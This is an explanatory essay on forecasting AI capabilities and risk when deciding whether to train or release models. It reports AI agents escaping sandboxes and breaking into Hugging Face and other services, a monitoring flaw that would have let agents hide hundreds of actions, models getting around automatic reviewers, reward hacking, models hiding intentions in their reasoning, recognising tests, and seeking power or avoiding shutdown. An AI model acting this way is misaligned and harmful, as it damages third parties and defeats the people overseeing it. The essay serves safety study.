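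A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 15 months of progress on the fastest trend and 2.7 years on the slowest. Part of the gap arises because METR records how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while someone who knows a project well may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work. He also finds that the real-work figure is growing more slowly than METR's, so a forecaster can't simply divide METR's figure by 33.

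Results differ for tasks that AI systems complete less reliably. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, unaided success at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The systems succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at this lower success rate more than doubled in seven months.

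The success rate a forecaster should use depends on the danger. Someone trying to break into a computer can make many attempts and needs only one to work, so a success rate of 20% may be enough. A company that wants to leave an AI system in charge of a laboratory needs far higher reliability. A forecast based on an 80% success rate could make the danger of break-ins look much further away than it is.

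METR's newest tests support part of Naam's criticism. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is difficult to define. Trends on checkable tasks are therefore more useful for forecasting hacking skill than for forecasting research judgement.

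### How well experts have done

A developer or government can ask people who know the field instead of extending a curve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions) about progress over the next few years. In 2025 it compared their answers with what had happened.

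| Result that AI systems reached by mid-2025 | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

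Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. One way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1. On the Olympiad question the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Four related questions are a small sample, but a safeguard planned around either group's expectations would probably have been late.

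People who work closely with the measurements have also been surprised. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. If the reported time horizon of a working week means about 40 hours, both happened, giving Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.50. METR has changed its tasks since the poll, so the comparison is approximate.

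The finding about Anthropic was another surprise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of Greenblatt's range matches the bottom of METR's.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, described AI systems that by now could do software tasks lasting months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the tasks that current systems handle reliably in real research work, although *AI 2027* measured task length on a scale like METR's and expected real work to lag behind. Experts have thus tended to underestimate test scores, while some have overestimated how quickly those scores would turn into dependable work. Correcting for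 one of these errors could easily make the other worse.

### Predicting a test before running it

A developer who claims to understand a model should be able to predict what it will do on a test it hasn't taken. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes measuring this ability directly. A developer would give a regulator a model and the results of its evaluations. The regulator would write new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs, and describe them to the developer in detail. The developer, without access to the model, would then predict whether the model would succeed at each task, and the regulator would compare the predictions with the results.

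A developer whose predictions were little better than chance would show that it didn't know how its evaluation results carried over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring, or block deployment until the predictions improved. Chan suggests that companies could start by running the exercise internally, where little depends on the result.

Deciding what counts as a good score is hard. If a model fails 90 of 100 dangerous tasks, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. This group would also notice that failure was common, so the developer would have to identify at least some of the ten successes to beat the control group.

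The direction of the errors also matters. Two developers might each be right 90% of the time, with one missing ten dangerous abilities and the other predicting ten that the model didn't have. The first developer's errors are much worse for safety. But if a regulator punishes only underestimates, developers can protect themselves by predicting that every model will be dangerous. Chan proposes assessing the reasoning behind the predictions and penalizing developers who consistently overestimate.

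Chan himself raises the objection that the regulator could simply run the extra tests. If the model passes them, it may not matter whether the developer expected it to. This objection is persuasive when the tests cover most of the situations the model will face. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose model, because users will try things no tester thought of, and a record of correct predictions is also evidence about those untested situations. People might also be equally bad at predicting every model, which would leave little reason to keep repeating the prediction exercise.

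Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict models' scores on 53 tasks, then tested it on 13 tasks they had withheld. Its average error was slightly lower on the withheld tasks than on the ones it had trained on, which shows that some knowledge of how models improve carries over to new tests. However, the network could see the new model's early scores on each test, and all of the tests measured ability on questions with known answers. Good forecasts of these scores don't show that anyone can predict whether a model will deceive its users or break out of its restrictions.

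## Deciding whether to start or continue a training run

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. During reinforcement learning, models run code and use other tools, and a capable one can break into other people's systems without a malicious user telling it to. A developer deciding whether to start or continue a run therefore has to predict whether the model will become capable of serious harm, whether it will try, and whether staff could stop it in time.

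### How the ability to stop a run changes the forecasts needed

These predictions combine in the cost-loss rule. If *L* is the loss from a successful harmful act and *C* is the cost of pausing, going ahead is the better choice when

$$P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{not stopped}) < \frac{C}{L}$$

The probability of harm is the chance that the model is able to do the harm, multiplied by the chance that it tries if it is able, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it if it is able and tries. If the loss from the harm would be 1,000 times the loss from pausing, this product has to be below 0.1% for going ahead to be better than pausing.

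| Chance that staff fail to stop a harmful attempt | Highest acceptable chance that the model is able to do harm and tries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |

Suppose a developer will train a model only if the chance that it attempts a particular harm and staff miss the attempt is below 0.1%. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the model will be able to do the harm and a 5% chance that such a model would try, which gives a 2% chance of an attempt. If staff would miss only 1% of attempts, the developer can go ahead, and that would still be the right choice if the true chance of an attempt were 9%. If staff would miss 10% of attempts, the developer should pause until the chance of an attempt is below 1%.

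A more capable model is also harder to contain. Barriers that fail against 1% of attempts by today's models might fail against 20% of attempts by a model good enough at hacking to cross the danger line. The product in the example would then be 0.4%, four times the acceptable level. Containment tests therefore need attackers at least as capable as the model the run will produce, which is difficult because nobody has trained that model yet.

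Staff also have to act quickly enough. Since August 2026, OpenAI has aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. If the system indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The two steps can take an hour in total, which is fast enough to stop an attack that takes a day but not one that takes 20 minutes. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Most of the delay comes before that order, so faster detection would help more than a faster shutdown.

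### The July incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI test of hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026).

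OpenAI had wrongly predicted where trouble would arise. It had concentrated its monitoring on models that its employees were using and on its most advanced RL runs, which it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every test and training run that used tools. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had good enough safeguards but hadn't applied them where they were needed.

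OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities didn't catch the problem either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

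OpenAI may have been right to assess Sol as High, but agents running Sol still broke into another company. The framework set its levels by ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Even an accurate assessment of Sol's abilities therefore did little to protect against mistakes about how it would behave and whether anyone would notice.

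Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its research computers from running advanced models on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the suspended work item by item. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their runs to meet the new requirements. These mostly concerned isolation and monitoring. To resume work, staff had to show that its environment was secure, which is easier than predicting how the model would behave inside it.

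OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. With that much warning, staff could have managed with a poor forecast of the agents' behaviour. The replay is only moderately good evidence about future incidents because OpenAI expanded the system after this incident, and agents that expected such monitoring might act differently.

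### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

On 6 August, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. All OpenAI had observed was strong results on preliminary tests, but it predicted that more testing might show that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

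OpenAI's rule requires the company to add safeguards unless tests show that a model is *not* dangerous, whereas an ordinary threshold rule requires them only once tests show that it is. OpenAI's rule therefore needs only a weak forecast. Someone who thinks Astra has a 10% chance of being over the threshold and someone who thinks the chance is 90% would both have to add the safeguards.

Avoiding the safeguards takes much stronger evidence. Suppose OpenAI considers a danger ruled out when its probability is below 1%, and initially puts that probability at 20%. It runs a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A clean result lowers the probability to 2.7%, which is still above the threshold. A second clean result lowers it to 0.3%, provided the two tests don't tend to miss the same models.

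The rule also removes an incentive to avoid testing. If a company had to take precautions only after finding proof of danger, it could avoid them by not testing. OpenAI's rule requires precautions unless the company can rule the danger out, which it can't do without testing.

The main weakness is that "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability. Taken literally, it would apply to every capable model, since nobody can be certain that one lacks a given ability. OpenAI assessed Sol as High and not Critical, so it must have some cut-off in mind, but its announcement about Astra gives no probability. A company in a hurry could decide that a 5% chance counts as ruled out, and outsiders couldn't show that it had broken its own rule.

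Acting on weak forecasts produces false alarms. If the cut-off were 5% and OpenAI's probabilities were accurate, 19 of every 20 models right at the cut-off would not be Critical. That many false alarms is acceptable when the response is to isolate a model and monitor it closely, but OpenAI says that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI had earlier been even more cautious about the lower level, High. *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company planned as though each new model could reach High, which requires no forecast.

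Further testing confirmed the suspicion about Astra, and OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls. The rule worked here, but one correct alarm is little evidence of how many future alarms will be false. The rule also covers only ability, and the July incident had just shown that a model below the Critical threshold could do real damage.

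### The run that OpenAI held back

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer than its other training. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had observed this misalignment in existing models and was predicting that a larger run might produce it in a more capable one.

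OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after saying it would first gather evidence from smaller runs. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place. It had earlier described the delay as time to set higher standards for the run's training environment. It gave no separate results from the smaller runs.

OpenAI did publish tests of Astra's behaviour. Besides the traps that Astra ignored and Sol often fell for, it tested situations in which an automatic reviewer had just blocked one of the model's actions. The model could stop, look for a safer way, try something similar or get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. These results are encouraging, but the large run was for future versions of Astra, and further RL could change their behaviour. The security requirements were better evidence for restarting the run because they applied directly to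 it.

OpenAI had also modelled the traps on the July incident. Writing about an earlier set of failures in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz argues that learning from each failure works if it leads developers to the underlying problem. If they only patch one symptom after another, he writes, they are "sitting on a time bomb". In either case, the model would pass a test that resembles a known failure. To find out whether they had fixed the underlying problem, developers would need tests that differ from every failure they had already tried to fix.

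### Whether small runs predict large ones

Developers can predict some results of RL quite well from smaller amounts of training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's success rate rises during RL. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (G_{\text{mid}}/G)^{B}}$$

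*R* is the success rate after *G* GPU-hours, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *G*<sub>mid</sub> is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the success rate climbs. The researchers found that some training recipes had higher ceilings than others, while many smaller choices mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. With a stable recipe, they successfully predicted the performance of a single run up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

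The ceiling is hard to estimate from a very short run. For example, suppose two curves both start at 30% and have a *B* of 1, but one has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its midpoint at 3,000. After 500 GPU-hours, the curves are at 38.0% and 38.6%, a difference that a developer could easily mistake for noise. After 100,000, they are at 69% and 88%. A developer can't tell which curve its run is following until it has trained for long enough to see the curve bend.

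Developers also can't learn from a predicted success rate how the model is succeeding. A coding agent that cheats on its tests and one that solves the problems can have the same score. Developers would need a separate forecast of how often the model will cheat, and research on this gives mixed results. When Gao and colleagues trained language models against an imperfect reward model, the damage from optimizing too hard changed smoothly with the reward model's size. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulated settings such as traffic control, using rewards that differed slightly from what the designers wanted. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were given while doing worse at the intended task. In some settings, however, performance on the intended task dropped sharply once the agents passed a certain level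 of ability.

Neither study measured how often language-model agents exceed their authority, so OpenAI can't extrapolate a trend from either. But Pan and colleagues' result shows why good behaviour in a series of smaller runs might not continue, since an agent that can't exploit a flaw in its reward looks the same as one that isn't inclined to.

Developers can reduce this risk by testing a model at short intervals during training. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's rules, the company planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A developer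 that tested at every doubling would test the model at least twice during such a change. According to the assessment, a risky ability could conceivably emerge over a threefold increase or less. A developer that tested only at every fourfold increase could then discover the ability only after it had fully emerged.

A small training run can also be misleading if its tasks are too short. OpenAI's long-running model, described earlier, took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox. If smaller training runs had stopped every task after 30 minutes, they would have recorded no escapes, even if the models would have escaped given more time. OpenAI concluded that tests should be as long as the tasks the model will do in real use. That makes the tests slower and more expensive, which removes some of the advantage of starting small.

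Small training runs are more useful for finding reasons to wait than reasons to go ahead. A developer who sees a model misbehave in a small run has a specific problem to fix and good grounds for expecting it again in a larger run, but learns much less from seeing the model behave well.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, a research model in training reached the internet through the configuration error mentioned in the introduction. OpenAI had wrongly predicted that its new isolation would hold. Its monitoring worked much better than in July. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

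During the pause, OpenAI published what OpenAI's *Research and releases* describes as initial guidelines for safety cases during training. The Indian Express reports that they are built around alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to RL. They include the following recommendations:

- Developers should clean their training data and adjust their graders so that models don't earn rewards for cheating.
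- Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. As Baker and colleagues found, penalizing what a model writes there can teach it to hide its intentions.
- Developers should track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Developers should attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through an advanced run.
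- Monitoring should have a high hit rate and be able to pause a run automatically, and developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

The recommendation about checkpoints partly solves the problem of testing containment against a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can use the current model to attack the sandbox, train it a little further, and repeat the attack. This works only if the model's hacking skill doesn't jump between checkpoints and the model attacks as hard as it can when asked to.

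OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

To decide whether to resume training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, which they could use to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The company also said that none of the escape routes it found was both very easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors.

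This claim is much weaker than saying that no route remained. There could still be routes that are hard to find, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The standard is still sensible if the monitoring is reliable, because staff can then stop an agent that gets out.

The discoveries are ambiguous evidence, because they show both that the agents were good at finding flaws and that there were many to find. Two teams can estimate how many remain by searching separately and comparing their findings. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's list. This suggests that the second team finds about half of all flaws, so the total is about 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about 4. The number remaining is probably higher, since flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other.

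In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found a weakness in the monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. The weakness is serious because OpenAI relies on monitoring in case it is wrong about containment. It could tolerate such an error in September because its monitors were working, but if an agent could evade both containment and monitoring, staff would have to depend on its good behaviour. METR will now examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

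OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the safeguards the company now uses at each stage from research to public use. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before the public can. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and continually uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandboxes. As a model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment.

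Under this plan, a developer can begin training with a poor forecast of the model's behaviour and improve it before giving the model more freedom. But OpenAI must gather its first evidence of good behaviour in a sealed environment, where the model has fewer opportunities to misbehave. The first employees to use the model outside that environment are partly testing whether it still behaves well there.

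### Anthropic's delay

OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong or a test had given a worrying result, but Anthropic delayed a run without either. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company wanted more time to protect its technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident or credible concern about one.

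A decision made before training has to rest entirely on forecasts, because there are no checkpoints to test. Anthropic only had to judge that its security and alignment methods might not be ready for a more capable model and that six weeks of work would improve them, so it didn't need a precise forecast. The risk of theft is a good reason to decide before training, since a company can switch off its own copy of a model but not a stolen one.

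The disadvantage of such a delay depends on what competitors do meanwhile. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic can reduce that disadvantage by continuing its smaller research projects, as it is doing.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Like OpenAI's rule for Astra, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. It also has the same weakness, because nobody outside the company can tell what progress would satisfy Anthropic.

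Anthropic's formal policy gives less assurance than it once did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that an earlier generation of company policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that version 3 dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay therefore shows what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do then, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do in a closer race. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training when the risks are unacceptable.

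When a newly trained model advances Anthropic's capabilities, the company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using it to help build more powerful successors. Researchers would use the time to examine the model. Amodei proposed an initial industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days for such work.

The length of the wait affects which problems researchers are likely to find. Two weeks of testing would be enough to catch a fault that shows up every few days, but would probably miss one that shows up once a month. If a fault appears at random times, once every 30 days on average, the chance of seeing it at least once is 37% in 14 days, 86% in 60 days and 95% in 90 days. More time would help much less if the model recognised that it was being examined and behaved well until the wait was over.

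## Approving deployment

A developer deciding whether to release a model can test the finished version, which nobody can do before a training run. But testers can check only a small fraction of what the public will ask. If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure too rare for testers to see may still happen every day. To approve the release, the developer needs an upper bound on how often harmful failures happen. The bound has to cover requests that no tester thought of, including those from people trying to make the model fail.

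A developer can begin training a model with a poor forecast partly because the developer can keep it in a sandbox and watch everything the model does with tools. Release also removes some of this protection, because customers connect the model to their own email, files and software.

The bound must be lower for more harmful failures. A chatbot that invents a book title 10,000 times a day is a nuisance, but one that gives somebody working instructions for a chemical weapon even once could contribute to many deaths.

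### The rule of three

The introduction's bound of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* clean tests assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If *p* is the chance of failure on each use, the bound comes from setting the chance of passing every test, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and taking logarithms:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

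$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a developer whose model passes *n* tests without a failure can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is at most 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such sets of tests would produce no failures. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most once in 1,000 uses. At 10 million uses a day, that allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests.

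| Failures the developer could accept, at 10 million uses a day | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 a day | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 a year | 1 in 3.65 billion | 11 billion |

A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer who sees one failure in 3,000 tests can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630.

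Whether computing time is an obstacle depends on how long each test takes. If each test takes a minute, 10,000 copies of a model could finish 30 million tests in 50 hours. If each test is a task that takes the model a day, the same copies would need about eight years. The results also need grading, and an automated grader that wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000 tests would produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

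The tests also have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of one request may count for little more than one test, because a model that handles the first safely will probably handle the rest safely too. A developer with 3,000 safe results on 30 kinds of request has good evidence about those kinds but much weaker evidence about any others.

### What engineers learned from testing software

Engineers faced this problem long before large language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991), considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

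In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars did no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

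Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should expect after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and has watched it run for a time *t*₀ without a failure, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The program thus has a 50% chance of continuing to work for as long as it already has. If we count uses instead of hours, an observer who has seen 3,000 uses without a failure would put the chance of another 3,000 without one at 50%, and the chance of getting through a day of 10 million uses without one at 0.03%.

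An observer with good reason to expect reliability would give much better odds, but that reason would have to come from outside the tests. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who needs even odds that a system will last a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. That person must have almost all of the required confidence before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Testers had run the program for nearly 12 times as long to make it less than four times as reliable. This is probably because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so testers are left looking for rarer ones. In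 data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

AI developers can expect similar diminishing returns when they train away the failures that testers find. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and this problem is worse for AI developers. A programmer can often see which parts of a program a one-line change affects, but further training changes parameters throughout a network. Tests that the model passed before the further training are therefore weaker evidence about the model afterwards.

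Adding a second safeguard, such as a filter on the model's answers, is more promising. If the two safeguards fail independently, this can greatly reduce the testing needed, as in the earlier example of two monitors.

Butler and Finelli examined the same hope in ordinary software, where separate teams each write a version of a program and the versions vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In experiments with real programs, several versions were more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. Similarly, a request confusing enough to get past a model's training may well get past the filter too. To check this,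 a developer needs to test the filter on requests the model has failed on, but if the model passed every test, the developer has no such requests to use.

Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers can often measure modest levels of reliability accurately, provided that the tests are representative of real use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A developer can therefore approve a model on test results alone when one failure in 1,000 or even 100,000 uses would be tolerable. For the rarest and worst failures, the developer needs another source of evidence.

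### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

One possible source is the information that an ordinary test throws away. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may answer it on the thousandth. A tester who sends the request once records a pass and learns nothing about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that closeness and use it to forecast failures in a much larger set of requests. Their method has five steps:

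1. Collect about 1,000 queries of the kind that people will send after release, such as attempts to get instructions for making a toxic gas.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the harmful output. Researchers can send the query many times and count the harmful answers. For one specific answer, they can calculate the chance directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token.
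3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities, because most of the risk comes from queries like these.
4. Fit a power law to how the probability rises as queries get rarer.
5. Extend the power law to the number of queries expected after release, such as 100,000.

If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the power law is

$$-\ln Q(n) = \frac{c}{n^{k}}$$

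where *c* and *k* are constants that researchers fit to the ten queries. Jones and colleagues take this form from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns whatever the rest of the data look like. The method assumes one of the three, the Gumbel distribution.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the value fell by a quarter when *n* increased tenfold. Under the power law, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 5.2 for one query in 10,000 and 3.9 for one in 100,000. A value of 3.9 corresponds to a probability of 2%, so the worst of 100,000 queries would get a harmful answer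 about once in 50 attempts, compared with about once in 1,000 for the worst query in the test.

Many queries can together pose a serious risk even if each one is unlikely to get a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries had a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

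### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples of queries to forecast results in larger ones. With 900 queries, their forecast for the worst query among 90,000 was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and models, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries instead of using only the most dangerous ones, was off by a factor of about 250.

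Many of these probabilities were so small that an error of a factor of 50 made no practical difference. The average error in the probability itself was less than 2 percentage points. The method also tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Its forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20.

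Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sent each query at least 100 times and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

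The researchers also tried to forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions under each one. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the bad choice the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts in those cases. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

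As with other forecasts, errors this large matter only when the predicted failure rate is close to the acceptable limit. A developer who can accept one failure in 10 million uses could rely on a forecast of one in 10 billion, but not on a forecast of one in 20 million.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to one day of 10 million uses is a 10,000-fold extrapolation, and a year of use at that rate is 365 times larger still. Jones and colleagues expect the power law to hold at these scales, but they haven't tested it because generating enough queries would be too expensive.

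### When use differs from the tests

The method also assumes that queries after release will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source, so their measured errors don't include the effect of any difference between them. In practice, attackers change their requests after each refusal, and people use models in ways the developers didn't expect.

A few unusual users can raise the failure rate well above the forecast. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from a skilled attacker, and these queries are 1,000 times as likely to cause a failure as those in the test. The overall failure rate would then be roughly double the developer's forecast. If one query in 100 came from such attackers, the rate would be about 11 times the forecast.

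A developer can reduce this problem by first releasing the model to a small group and drawing test queries from what they ask. After the full release, the developer can keep measuring elicitation probabilities on current queries and update the forecast as people's behaviour changes. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method this way to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. These steps make the forecast more reliable, but the developer gets some of the evidence only after approving the release.

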